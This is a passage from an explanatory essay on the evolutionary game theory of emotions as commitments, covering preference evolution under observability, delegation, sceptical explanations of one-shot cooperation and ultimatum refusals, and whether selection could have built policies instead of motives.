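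Heifetz and colleagues also assume that players can vary their acts by tiny amounts, that payoffs change smoothly, that players settle on definite acts instead of randomising, and that everyone can see everyone else's preferences. The trust game played in whole euros does not meet these conditions. A trustee whose guilt is worth less than 4 euros still keeps everything, so nobody trusts her and her guilt earns her nothing. Selection therefore could not build up strong guilt from nothing in small steps unless weaker guilt was useful outside this game.

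Finally, selfish people, who care only about fitness, may fail to take over and yet survive. Alger and Weibull describe a case that Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull analysed in 1995. Two people want the same prize. If both yield, they get 2 each. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they lose 1 each. Selfish people who meet one another fight two times in three and average 2/3. Someone who always fights, and whom others recognise as a fighter, gets 4 from every selfish person she meets, because yielding to her is better than losing 1. Fighters therefore spread, but as they do, they meet each other more often and lose 1 each time. Selfish people survive because they yield to fighters and lose nothing. The population settles at 10/13 fighters and 3/13 selfish people, where both types average 2/13.

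### What the other player can see

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, examined games with a fixed list of acts, a setup that suits the trust game and similar games better. They let selection act on all possible preferences over outcomes and varied how often players could see each other's preferences.

When players can always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players could not both do better by switching to another shared strategy. The prisoner's dilemma from Frank's model, in which two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each, shows why. Suppose everybody defects, and a few newcomers arrive who find mutual cooperation so satisfying that it feels like earning 7. When one of them meets an ordinary defector, she expects him to defect and does the same. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and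 cooperate, because that feels like earning 7 and cheating would earn only 6. If newcomers are 1% of the population and pairs meet at random, they earn 2.02 on average, while everyone else earns 2. They gain this advantage by recognising each other, without having to choose their partners as Frank's cooperators do.

The two sellers' wasteful equilibrium at *t* = 1/5 is vulnerable for the same reason. Newcomers who recognised each other could each bring 1/4 and earn 1/8, while treating other sellers exactly as before. The sellers end up worse off only if mutation can produce nothing but a taste for selling. Results of this kind therefore depend heavily on which preferences the modeller allows.

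When players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone cares only about fitness. Any equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose fitness by deviating is stable, however little fitness it gives them. Suppose two people gain 2 units of fitness each if they both go to the river, 1 each if they both go to the hill, and nothing if they miss each other. A population that always meets at the hill will keep doing so, because a newcomer who prefers the river will find nobody there. If people could recognise each other's preferences, those who prefer the river would meet each other there and everyone else at the hill, so always meeting at the hill would no longer be stable.

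Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, selection in a broad class of games favours people who care only about fitness, once the population is large enough. Similarly, Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, found that people with hidden preferences will at least behave as if they cared only about fitness. Their actual preferences may still differ, because selection cannot remove, for example, a sense of guilt that no situation ever triggers.

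Population size matters, as Alger and Weibull illustrate with an ultimatum game by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler. Ten people meet in pairs to divide 2 euros, each playing once as proposer and once as responder, and proposers can offer either half or 10 cents. Nine of them accept anything. The tenth dislikes the 10-cent offer enough to reject it, but no one can tell who she is, so everyone offers 10 cents. She earns 1.90 euros as proposer and nothing as responder. The others earn 10 cents as responders and 1.90 as proposers, except that one time in nine they propose to her and earn nothing in that role. They average 1.79, less than she does. With 20 people her advantage disappears. Her preference spreads in the small group because she never has to face a responder like herself, not because her refusals deter anyone, so this is not commitment.

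Hidden preferences can also depart from fitness when people with the same rare preferences meet more often than they would by chance, as relatives do. Selection then favours a partly Kantian motive, a concern with what would happen if others acted as one does. In most of these models, however, people meet at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) describes the indirect approach as incomplete because people's preferences affect whom they pair up with.

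People can usually see each other's preferences only some of the time. If the two sellers can see each other's preferences in a share *v* of their meetings, *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* implies that *t*, the taste for selling, settles at 2*v*/(9 + *v*). This is 1/5 when they always see each other's preferences, 0.105 when they see them half the time, and 0.022 when they see them one time in ten. The sellers' commitment weakens gradually as preferences become harder to see, and the taste for selling disappears completely only if they never see them.

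In games with a fixed list of acts, the change can be more abrupt. Dekel and colleagues found that their conclusions about definite acts mostly hold if players almost always or almost never see each other's preferences. The exception is that a poor but strict equilibrium, such as meeting at the hill, may stop being stable as soon as there is any chance of seeing the other player's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that this depends on how accurately players see them. Dekel and colleagues assumed that players rarely see each other's preferences but see them perfectly when they do. If players instead get an almost uninformative signal, every strict equilibrium is stable, no matter how often they get one. Frank's signs of character are more like these weak signals than like perfect observation, so the instability result may not apply to them.

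Players might also not need to see each other's preferences if they can watch each other's behaviour. Suppose our first seller values sales at 1/4 and her rival doesn't know it. He has been bringing 1/3, so she brings 0.46. He cuts back to 0.27, she raises hers to 0.49, and they end up at 1/2 and 1/4, the same quantities as if he had known her preference. Heifetz and colleagues mention this kind of adjustment as a reason to take their results seriously even where preferences are hidden. But the sellers are now playing repeatedly rather than once, and a patient seller who cared only about profit could bring 1/2 from the start and wait for him to adjust. Foresight would then serve her as well as the taste for sales does.

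### Wanting different things from different people

So far, a player's preferences have concerned outcomes, no matter whom she is playing against, but people are not like that. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, point out that responders in ultimatum experiments treat the same offer differently depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Responders seem to care what kind of person made the offer. Herold and Kuzmics kept the set-up of Dekel and colleagues but let a player's preferences depend on the other player's type, and the prediction of efficiency no longer held.

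In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects is sure of at least 2. Imagine a population whose members, on meeting their own kind, each want to do the opposite of what the other does. In equilibrium, two such people each cooperate at random half the time and earn 3 on average, though they could earn 4 by always cooperating. When they meet anyone of a different type, they want only to keep that person's payoff as low as possible, so they defect. Newcomers who cooperate among themselves can no longer spread. While they are rare, they nearly always meet residents, who hold them to 2 at most, and the residents go on earning 3 from one another. The residents don't need to identify a newcomer's type, as long as they can tell that she isn't one of them.

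Herold and Kuzmics proved in general that if players see each other's types nearly all the time, any outcome in which everyone follows the same strategy can be stable, so long as it gives each player more than she could guarantee herself against an opponent trying to hurt her. Preferences that ignore the other player's type are also fragile. Suppose everyone in a population cooperates and earns 4. A variant might appear that feels the same about everyone alive but would adore a certain type of person who does not yet exist. Because nothing triggers this adoration, the variant does as well as everyone else and may become common by chance. If the adored type then appears, she can defect against people who are glad to let her, and earn almost 6.

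Hirshleifer's passions made a person's response depend on what the other person had done. In Herold and Kuzmics's model, the response depends on who the other person is, and the resulting hostility to strangers can protect a good arrangement or a bad one. The evolution of visible preferences can therefore explain why people have motives other than fitness, but it doesn't predict how they will act on them, so the theory could fit equally well whether people cooperate or not.

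### Hiring someone who wants something else

A person can also gain from altered motives by hiring someone who has them. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed this for firms in 1987, with an example that Alger and Weibull retell. Two firms make the same product at a cost of 1 per unit and sell it for 2 minus the total quantity, so their profits follow the same formula as those of the two sellers discussed earlier. Each owner hires a manager, decides how much her bonus should depend on profit and how much on revenue, and lets the other firm see the contract.

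A manager who is paid for profit alone brings a quantity of 1/3 to market. If an owner puts a weight of 80% on profit and 20% on revenue, the manager behaves as though each unit cost 0.8 to make, which is the same as getting 0.2 of enjoyment from each unit sold. When each owner chooses the best reply to the other's contract, both choose these weights. Their calculations lead to the same value of *t* as selection does, and like the evolved sellers, they earn 2/25 each instead of 1/9. Heifetz and colleagues also showed that in almost every game of the kind they studied, a player can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from her own.

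The comparison fits Frank's theory well. Fitness corresponds to the owner, and anger or guilt to the manager's bonus. The manager really wants revenue, and need not know why the owner wants her to pursue it. Unlike selection, though, an owner can show her rival one contract and secretly sign another, or tear up the contract once he has cut his output. The owner's commitment therefore depends on law or publicity to stop her. An evolved taste is harder to revoke because nobody can renegotiate it.

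Owners can also write contracts that refer to each other. Herold and Kuzmics note that their result resembles one by Ehud Kalai and colleagues, in which players choose commitment devices that respond to the other player's device. Each owner in the example could instruct her manager to bring 1/4 if the other firm's manager has the same instructions, and otherwise to bring enough to push the price to zero. Both firms would then earn 1/8. Such an instruction makes one firm's act depend on how the other firm decides, which the evolutionary models do not allow. Selection in those models can change what an agent wants, but every agent still picks the act that best satisfies its preferences.

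## The view that human emotions are not commitments

The models discussed so far show that a person can benefit from being bound by a motive that others can see, but a number of biologists, economists and philosophers doubt that human anger and guilt evolved for this reason. They accept that people refuse insulting offers, return money they could keep and cooperate with strangers, even in anonymous laboratory experiments. Commitment theorists think the emotions behind this behaviour evolved to assure others of how a person will act, and still operate when that assurance is no longer useful. The sceptics explain the same behaviour without assuming that anyone benefited from being known to be committed.

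### A stranger who may come back

The simplest sceptical explanation is that our feelings suit the small groups of our ancestors, who met almost everyone repeatedly, and misfire among strangers, just as a taste for sugar and fat misfires where food is plentiful. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) sets out the case against this "big mistake" hypothesis. Hunter-gatherers probably did meet strangers, for instance when trading or feuding. People also respond to whether their behaviour could affect them later, since they cooperate less when a game will not be repeated and more when others are watching.

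Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, proposed a version that avoids these objections. It accepts that our ancestors had many one-shot encounters and assumes only that they could not be certain which ones they were. Someone who cooperates in a one-shot encounter suffers a single small loss, while someone who defects at the start of what could have been a long relationship loses all its benefits. Because the second mistake does so much more harm, selection should favour people who often make the first.

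To test this, they simulated 500 agents who met in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. In their main examples, cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3, and half of the pairs played a single round while the others played several. Agents didn't know for certain which kind of encounter they were in. Each saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated encounters and used it to work out which kind was more likely. If an agent concluded that the encounter was one-shot, it cooperated with an inherited probability. Agents that cooperated played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move, while agents that defected did so in every round. The inherited probability started near zero, in line with standard theory. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional mutations, for 10,000 generations.

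Agents often evolved to cooperate even when they believed an encounter was one-shot. When that belief was wrong 16% of the time, they cooperated in 87% of cases if repeated encounters averaged five rounds, and in 96% if the average was ten. When it was wrong only 7% of the time, they still cooperated in 47% of cases with an average of ten rounds.

For example, suppose an agent's partner plays tit for tat. Cooperating in a one-shot encounter loses the agent 1. Defecting in an encounter that would have lasted ten rounds earns it 3 once instead of 2 in every round, a loss of 17. If the chance of repetition is 16%, defecting loses 2.72 on average and cooperating loses 0.84.

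In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the strength of evidence they needed to conclude that an encounter was one-shot could evolve. They came to need such strong evidence that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot encounters and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Selection could therefore produce generosity either by changing agents' motivations or by distorting their beliefs.

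An agent that reasoned better would need neither change. The rule that Delton and colleagues describe as conventionally rational treats a 16% chance of meeting again as if it were zero. An agent that multiplied each payoff by its probability would cooperate out of self-interest. Generosity towards strangers then benefits the agent on average, even if nobody else can tell who is generous.

The result depends on which strategies the agents can use. In these simulations, an agent that defected in the first round could never make up for it. McNally and Tanner objected in 2011 that a more flexible agent could defect first, then cooperate if the encounter continued. The table gives this agent's payoffs against a partner who begins by cooperating, when the encounter has a 16% chance of lasting ten rounds.

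| What the agent does | One round | Ten rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates from the start | 2 | 20 | 4.88 |
| Always defects | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Defects once, then cooperates; the partner retaliates once | 3 | 18 | 5.40 |
| Defects once, then cooperates; the partner overlooks it | 3 | 21 | 5.88 |

In 2014 Matthew Zefferman ran simulations that included repentant and forgiving agents. Raihani and Bshary report that including these agents greatly reduced the advantage of cooperating in apparently one-shot encounters, and that in some cases selection favored defecting first over cooperating from the start.

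Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* that their model predicts this. In the Zefferman simulations where one-shot cooperation failed to evolve, defecting in the first round was the best choice even for an agent certain of a long relationship, as in the last row of the table. Under those conditions, an agent loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one.

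A partner who retaliates only once is a harder case for Delton and Krasnow. Defecting first then lowers one's payoff by 2 in a long relationship and raises it by 1 in a one-shot encounter, so cooperating first is better only if the chance of meeting again is above one in three. The amount of generosity that uncertainty can explain therefore depends on how readily people forgive a bad start. In Delton and Krasnow's example, a tired traveller refuses to share a taxi at the airport and discovers at his job interview that the man he turned away chairs the department. The chair may not give him a second chance, but many other people would.

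Other models with flexible agents also weaken the argument. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) showed that selection can favour agents that defect on impulse but cooperate if they stop to think and see that their act will have repercussions. In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), a little strategic flexibility removed any meaningful effect of repeated interaction. Agents evolved to start with small transfers and then give less and less, whether or not they would meet again.

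If Delton and colleagues are right, people should be more generous when a future relationship seems more likely, longer or more valuable, and it should make no difference whether others can judge their character. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* discusses a diner much like Frank's traveller. Frank's traveller tips to maintain an honest disposition, but on the uncertainty account, the diner tips because selection made people slow to rule out a future relationship.

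### Refusal as a cheap mistake

Delton and colleagues modelled generosity, but refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game is not generous, since it leaves both players with less. In 1995 John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson suggested that such refusals might survive because they cost the responder so little. Suppose two people are dividing 10 euros, and the responder will accept 2 euros but not 1. If the proposer offers 1 euro, the responder loses only that euro by refusing, while the proposer loses the 8 euros he could have kept by offering 2. Selection therefore acts more strongly against proposers who make low offers than against responders who refuse them, so these responders persist long enough to make generous offers worthwhile.

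Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, built this idea into a simulation of 100 players. Each player inherited two numbers, the share of the money it offered and the smallest share it would accept, and played everyone else in both roles. Higher earners reproduced more often, and Rand and colleagues could adjust how strongly earnings affected reproduction (the selection strength). Occasionally a new player mutated, receiving two random numbers instead of its parent's. For some combinations of selection strength and mutation rate, players offered 30% to 50% on average and demanded 20% to 35%, which are the usual ranges in experiments.

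Chance plays an important part. Suppose fair players offer 4 euros out of 10 and refuse anything less, while stingy players offer 1 and accept anything. If each pair plays both roles, two players of the same type earn 10 euros each. When a fair player meets a stingy one, the fair player earns 6 and the stingy one 4, because the fair player refuses the stingy offer. Fair players therefore earn more on average once they make up over 40% of the population. If selection is weak, they can reach that share by chance.

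Selection can also undo this. Among fair players, a lenient player who offers 4 but accepts anything earns as much as a fair player does, and earns 1 euro more from each stingy player. Leniency then spreads, and stingy players do well again because they earn 13 euros from each lenient player. Refusal never benefits the individual here, because proposers do not adjust their offers to each responder. Refusal survives only while new refusers keep appearing or selection is too weak to remove them.

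Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, traced most of the result to the way the simulation produced mutants. It drew their offers and demands at random from 0 to 100%, which gives an average of 50%. If players demand 5%, nearly every mutant will demand more, so mutation pushes the average up even as selection pulls it down. When they limited mutations to steps of up to 10 percentage points either way, offers and demands stayed low over a wider range of conditions and reached the levels seen in experiments only under even weaker selection.

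Rand and colleagues also tried small mutations and found qualitatively the same results. They anticipated the objection that weak selection simply lets strategies drift, and replied that the most common strategy in their simulations was fair, so fairness was not just an effect of drift on the average. Akdeniz and van Veelen grant that it has some effect that certain mistakes reduce payoffs more than others. But average offers and demands settle at 50% with no selection and fall towards zero with strong selection. Choosing the strength of selection can therefore produce any average in between, so matching the average is poor evidence that the model is right.

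With more frequent mutation, the simulations can match the experiments under stronger selection, but the mutation rates become implausible. The highest rate that Rand and colleagues plotted gives one new player in ten a random strategy, which is far too many for genetic inheritance. They suggest that mutation could also represent people experimenting or misjudging what others do. This makes high rates more believable, although a responder hardly needs to experiment to learn that rejecting 1 euro means losing that euro.

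The cheap-mistake account also predicts the distribution of individuals' minimum demands. If refusing is only an error, the most common minimum demand should be zero, and higher demands should be progressively rarer because they cost more. According to Akdeniz and van Veelen, experiments do not find this pattern, which counts against every model in which refusing never benefits the person who refuses. Rand and colleagues were more cautious, noting that few studies had published such distributions and that those few disagreed.

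By contrast, the commitment theory allows the most common demand to be well above zero, as it can be in a model that Nowak, Page and Sigmund published in 2000. In that model, proposers can find out how little a responder will accept. Responders who accept less then get lower offers, so it is better to be someone who refuses low offers.

### Signals of which game people are playing

Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel accept that emotions help people cooperate, but think Frank misunderstood how. In *Emotions as strategic signals*, they argue that his theory, especially in its later versions, amounts to Gauthier's constrained maximisation, and they endorse Binmore's objection that no consistent mathematics allows it. They also think emotions are social signals, rather than states inside people as Frank assumes, and that the meaning of these signals, like that of words, depends on conventions that evolved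 culturally.

In their account, these signals help people work out which game they are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma from Frank's model, cheating a cooperator earns 6 and cooperating with one earns 4. Suppose cheating a cooperator makes someone feel as bad as losing 3. Cheating is then worth only 3 to her, so she would rather cooperate with a cooperator, though she still prefers to defect against a defector. Two people like this are playing an assurance game. Each can learn from the other's emotional display how strongly the other cares, which helps them coordinate. A display would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, where both would rather cheat even after counting everything they care about.

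Frank defended the detection of sincerity in a reply the same year, and Ross and Dumouchel answered him in *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004). If an emotion is a public convention, an observer has no hidden feeling to detect.

The charge about game theory is weaker against Frank's 1987 model, which changed people's tastes but not their reasoning and so did not need constrained maximisation. The indirect evolutionary approach likewise keeps two sets of payoffs. The people in the example are playing an assurance game if one counts their feelings, and a prisoner's dilemma if one counts only fitness. Ross and Dumouchel are right that the game is no longer a dilemma once feelings are counted. But selection acts on the fitness payoffs, and there a person who feels no guilt earns 6 by cheating someone who does. The assurance game does not explain why such people have not taken over, which is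 Frank's question.

A convention does not solve the problem either, because a person without guilt can learn to send the same signal. Even in the assurance game, someone who expects to defect has a reason to look friendly, because she gets 3 if the other player cooperates and only 2 if both defect. People might stop believing someone whose past conduct had contradicted her signals, but strangers in a one-shot game do not know her history.

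The two theories differ about where emotional signals should work and when emotions should affect behaviour. If the signals are conventions, they should vary between societies and have less effect on outsiders who have not learned them. If they are hard to fake because they depend on involuntary bodily reactions, as Pinker suggested, they should work more easily across cultures. A signal also has no purpose without an audience, so Ross and Dumouchel's account does not obviously explain why someone would refuse money in private. The commitment theory does, because if people became angry only in front of an audience, their threats to act in private would be empty.

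### Group norms and preferences from other games

Zefferman instead concluded from his simulations that people cooperate with strangers because they learn the norms of their group. According to the theory of cultural group selection, groups with cooperative norms outcompete groups without them. Newcomers adopt local customs, which keeps groups different from one another even when people move between them. Under these conditions, selection may favour people who are ready to cooperate with fellow members and to punish those who don't, even when nobody is watching.

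This theory predicts that people will be generous to their own group but not to outsiders, and that generosity will vary between societies. The commitment theory requires neither, since a promise to an outsider can be as valuable as a promise to a neighbour. *Super-additive cooperation* models group competition and repeated interaction, and finds that neither sustains cooperation alone. Together they often produced agents who cooperated within their group and were uncooperative towards outsiders. A one-shot experiment in Papua New Guinea found the same pattern.

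Raihani and Bshary list several objections to cultural group selection. People are selective about whom they imitate and do not copy costly habits blindly. Cooperation can vary as much within one culture as researchers had found between cultures, and local conditions explain some of that variation. The theory also has difficulty explaining results from the laboratory, where people have no particular reason to treat an anonymous partner as a member of their own group. In real life, fellow group members are the people they are most likely to meet again.

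Refusals in the ultimatum game raise a further difficulty. Rand and colleagues point out that a group whose members offer and accept tiny amounts earns as much on average as a group whose members divide everything fairly. Competition between groups therefore doesn't favor fairness in this game, and every refusal makes the group poorer. A defender of group norms could answer that refusing expresses a dislike of greed that helps the group in other situations, but then the preference evolved for those situations and people merely carry it over to the ultimatum game.

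Explanations of this second sort, in which preferences spill over from one game to another, need to identify the original game. Cooperation among relatives, an obvious candidate, produces the wrong preferences. Suppose a responder values the proposer's euros at half her own, as selection might arrange between siblings. If he offers her 1 euro out of 4, refusing would cost her 1 euro and him 3, and she would regret both losses, so she accepts. As a trustee, she keeps all 6 euros, because a euro returned is worth only half as much to her as a euro kept. (She might return some if the other player were much poorer and needed the money more.) Spite would make her refuse the low offer if she valued each euro he lost at more than a third of a euro, but a spiteful trustee would also return nothing.

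Many economists instead describe people as averse to inequality, so that they will pay to help someone who has less and to hurt someone who has more. This fits behavior in both games, but selection among relatives does not predict it, since a sibling is equally related whether he has more or less. The commitment theory explains both responses as commitments, with the harm serving as a threat and the help as a promise.

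Raihani and Bshary suggest that people in laboratory experiments may act as if they were playing other games. In one, a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Each would prefer the other to clear it, but would rather do all the shovelling than stay stuck. If many real problems are like this, being willing to contribute even when others may not is ordinary self-interest. Traders in the past could also hand over goods a little at a time and stop if the other side stopped, which would have made trade between strangers safe without any promise. People accustomed to such arrangements may cooperate in an experiment that gives them a single irreversible choice.

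A related idea, the social heuristics hypothesis, is that people develop quick habits from what usually works in daily life. *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* describes its main prediction, which is that where cooperation is usually beneficial, people should cooperate more in one-shot dilemmas when they rely on intuition and less when they work out which choice benefits them most in that case. If the behaviour is a habit from another game, experience with the new game should also weaken it. The commitment theory does not predict either effect. A responder who refuses an offer out of anger already understands that she is giving up money, so explaining the game to her again should not change her mind.

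## The view that evolution used motives because it could not build better reasoning

Even if the sceptics are wrong and refusals are commitments, it remains unclear why people have anger instead of a policy of refusing low offers, since the policy would work equally well if proposers knew about it. One answer is that evolution could change what people want far more easily than it could rebuild how they decide, because selection works by small changes to brains that use scarce energy.

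### Two reasons to want something other than fitness

A similar puzzle arises even without threats or promises. Only descendants count in evolution, yet people want food, warmth and sex for their own sake. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, attribute this to people's limited information. If an animal had all the information that bears on its number of descendants, it would choose best if it wanted only descendants.

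Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, prove a similar result for an animal that can take or pass up an opportunity, such as a risky meal. In one of their examples, the animal's chance of surviving if it eats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal can judge it exactly. Its chance if it goes hungry is always 1/3, but it doesn't know this, and its estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An animal that cares only about surviving picks the option that looks safer. An animal that also enjoys eating, ideally a third as much as it values survival, is more likely to survive.

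| What the animal knows | Chance of surviving if it wants only to survive | Chance of surviving if it also enjoys eating |
|---|---|---|
| It guesses the risk of going hungry | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| It knows the risk of going hungry | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The taste for food makes up for part of the animal's ignorance of the risks, but it harms an animal that knows them by making it eat when it should go hungry. An animal whose guesses are right on average may still benefit from an altered motive, because its errors change what it does only when the decision is close.

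*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) reports the same pattern in an early experiment with artificial agents. The researchers simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. They wanted it to eat as many worms as possible, but they could also reward it for doing things it had not done recently. This extra reward helped birds that planned only a few steps ahead but made no difference to those that planned eight or more steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm.

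In a second experiment, the bird could not see a worm until it reached it. A bird rewarded only for eating found about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random found one every 167. The best mixture of rewards put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, and a bird with these rewards found a worm every 13 steps. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked found one every 9 steps without a reward for novelty. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that altered rewards help limited agents in many environments and never help unlimited ones. However, each bird was alone, so no other agent could respond to what it wanted.

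The two sellers described earlier know everything relevant about their market and each other, and neither makes mistakes, yet a seller still profits from a taste for selling because a rival who knows about it brings less to market. Her rival's ability to reason helps her, since he has to work out what her taste will make her do. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, argue that selection favoured people who could work out what others want, and those are the people whom a visible motive can influence.

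An organism may have motives other than maximizing fitness because its reasoning is limited or because others respond to what it wants. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, distinguished these explanations and set aside the second because an organism that only appeared to have such motives would do even better than one that had them.

"Better reasoning" can mean calculating the consequences of each act more accurately, which would make a taste for food unnecessary but would not have saved Jones's briefcase. It can also mean a different decision procedure, such as a policy of suing thieves, which might have saved it. The view that evolution could not build better reasoning uses the second meaning. It needs thieves' responses to explain why a commitment to suing was useful to Jones, and the limits of selection to explain why that commitment came from anger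 rather than a policy.

### What selection could not easily build

Thinking takes energy, and brain size is limited because a baby's head must fit through the birth canal. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the human brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. These constraints are real, but figures for the whole brain do not show whether guilt takes less energy than following a rule. Guilt might take more, because a trustee who returns 4 euros by rule has little to work out, while the guilt-prone trustee compares four possible repayments and adjusts each for how bad she would feel.

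Limited reasoning might also explain why people refuse offers in the ultimatum game, without any appeal to commitment. In a model that Samuelson describes, people play this game, a longer game of offers and counter-offers, and a tournament that rewards extra mental capacity. Each addition to this capacity takes more resources than the last, so people may save resources by treating the ultimatum game like the longer game, where it makes sense to refuse a bad offer and wait for a better one. Samuelson contrasts this explanation with a dislike of inequality, which should lead people to refuse equally unequal outcomes in every game. But experiments suggest that people refuse some outcomes in the ultimatum game and accept similar ones in the "best-shot" game, where only the larger of two contributions counts.

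Another constraint is that an organism may not know the results of its ancestors' experience, even though its genes can carry them. Robson and Robalino compare two options. One produces two offspring two times in three and one otherwise, averaging 5/3. The other reverses the odds and averages 4/3. Someone who tries each option once and sticks with the more successful one, choosing at random if they tie, will settle on the worse option a third of the time and average 14/9. Someone born with a taste for the better option averages 5/3. After ten generations, her line will be about twice as large as the experimenter's.

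Some human tastes seem to work like this. Rayo and Robson cite evidence that people like the smell of mates whose immune systems are compatible with their own, although nobody is born knowing that compatibility matters for their children. Building in the knowledge itself would be much harder. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that even a summary of current knowledge about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and nobody could learn by trial and error, soon enough to benefit, which nutrients lead to healthy births.

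The argument is weaker for guilt than for nutrition, since children can learn fairly quickly that people avoid cheats. It may be harder to learn how much one loses by not being trusted, because a trustee whom nobody trusts never sees the 2 euros she could have earned.

Selection also has to modify what already exists. In the model Ely (2011) presents in *Kludged*, improvements tend to be small fixes that compensate for a design flaw without removing it. As these fixes accumulate, they can leave behaviour permanently worse than it could be, even if large innovations keep occurring. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* shows why it is hard to assemble a trait with many parts. Suppose gene B raises fitness by 5%, but only in the presence of gene A, which 1% of the population carries. B's average advantage is then 0.05%, and its chance of spreading to everyone is one in a thousand, so in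 practice A has to become common first.

A taste can be easier to build because selection can strengthen it gradually. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of making an animal like steak a little more. But weak guilt brings no benefit in the trust game, so it must have had some other use, such as restraining impatience. A weak tendency to follow policies might have had other uses too. What looks like a clumsy fix may also be a sensible compromise. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* makes this point about human memory, which seems badly designed only if one ignores the space a perfect memory would need and the time it would take to search.

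An abstract rule may also be difficult to encode in genes. An updateless policy refers to other people's predictions and to situations that never arose, so a brain would need those concepts before it could apply the rule. Guilt might need only a link between an unpleasant feeling and an event that the brain already notices. This is a conjecture, and innate knowledge of grammar would be evidence against it, because grammar is also abstract. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that people seem to be born with some of this knowledge, though they estimate that the basics of grammar would fit into a couple of dozen pages. Guilt also depends on abstract concepts, since a trustee cannot feel guilty about letting the trustor down unless she understands that he relied on her.

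### When nature's solution deserves deference

Bostrom and Sandberg devised a test for proposals to improve human beings by drugs, surgery or genetic changes. For any supposed improvement, they ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, they advise great caution, because the existing trait may have a benefit that nobody has noticed. A good answer might be that circumstances have changed since the trait evolved, that people value something other than fitness, or that selection could not produce the improvement.

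Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, distinguish several reasons why evolution can fail to produce a useful trait. Some traits, such as a titanium skeleton, are probably beyond any biological process. Others cannot evolve because every small step towards them reduces fitness. Our ancestors might have been better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection could not eliminate it. Other traits have not had enough time to spread. A recessive gene that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

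Suppose the proposed improvement is a person who feels no anger or guilt but keeps promises and carries out threats as a matter of policy. The table applies the test to each explanation of why people aren't already like that.

| Why people have emotions and not the policy | Does nature's solution deserve deference? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy would take too much energy | No, if food is now plentiful | Measurements of the whole brain, but no comparison of guilt with a policy |
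| Genes could supply a taste but not the knowledge behind it | No, if people can now learn what their ancestors could not | Good for tastes such as smell, weak for guilt |
| Each small step towards the policy would have lowered fitness | No, if people can adopt the whole policy at once | Plausible cases in the body, but only models for decision-making |
| Genes cannot encode so abstract a rule | No, if people can acquire the rule in another way | Conjecture, with grammar as an awkward case |
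| Others can read emotions but not policies | Yes, as long as this remains true | Depends on how well people read each other |

In the first four rows, selection failed to produce something better, so someone with other tools might succeed. In the last row, the emotions have an advantage that the policy lacks. Without them, a person would be exposed to thieves and unable to win trust, however well she reasoned.

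Bostrom and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly that evolution could not produce a trait. If selection could have reached the same trait by another route, we still need to explain why it didn't. Parents can teach their children an abstract rule such as keeping promises, so selection needed only to produce children who would learn the rule and stick to it, without encoding the rule in their genes. Someone who thinks evolution could not supply this policy must explain why this route would not have worked, or else accept that it did work and that people already have both the motives and the policy to some degree.

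An individual may also have reason to defer to a trait that does not benefit the population. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the peacock's tail. All peacocks might do better with shorter tails, but a single peacock with a short tail would find no mate. The sellers' taste for selling is similar, since neither seller gains by losing it alone.

### Letting other procedures compete

The indirect evolutionary approach cannot show whether motives work better than policies. Everyone in its models plays an equilibrium given their preferences, so preferences compete only with other preferences. A proof that guilt would spread among people who feel none does not show whether a policy would have done as well or better.

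In the market, for instance, a seller who brings 1/2 out of habit earns as much as one who brings 1/2 because she enjoys selling, provided her rival knows about the habit. A fixed habit can also protect the rival. If he always brings 1/3, her taste for selling lowers her profit instead of raising it, and he loses less than he would by cutting back.

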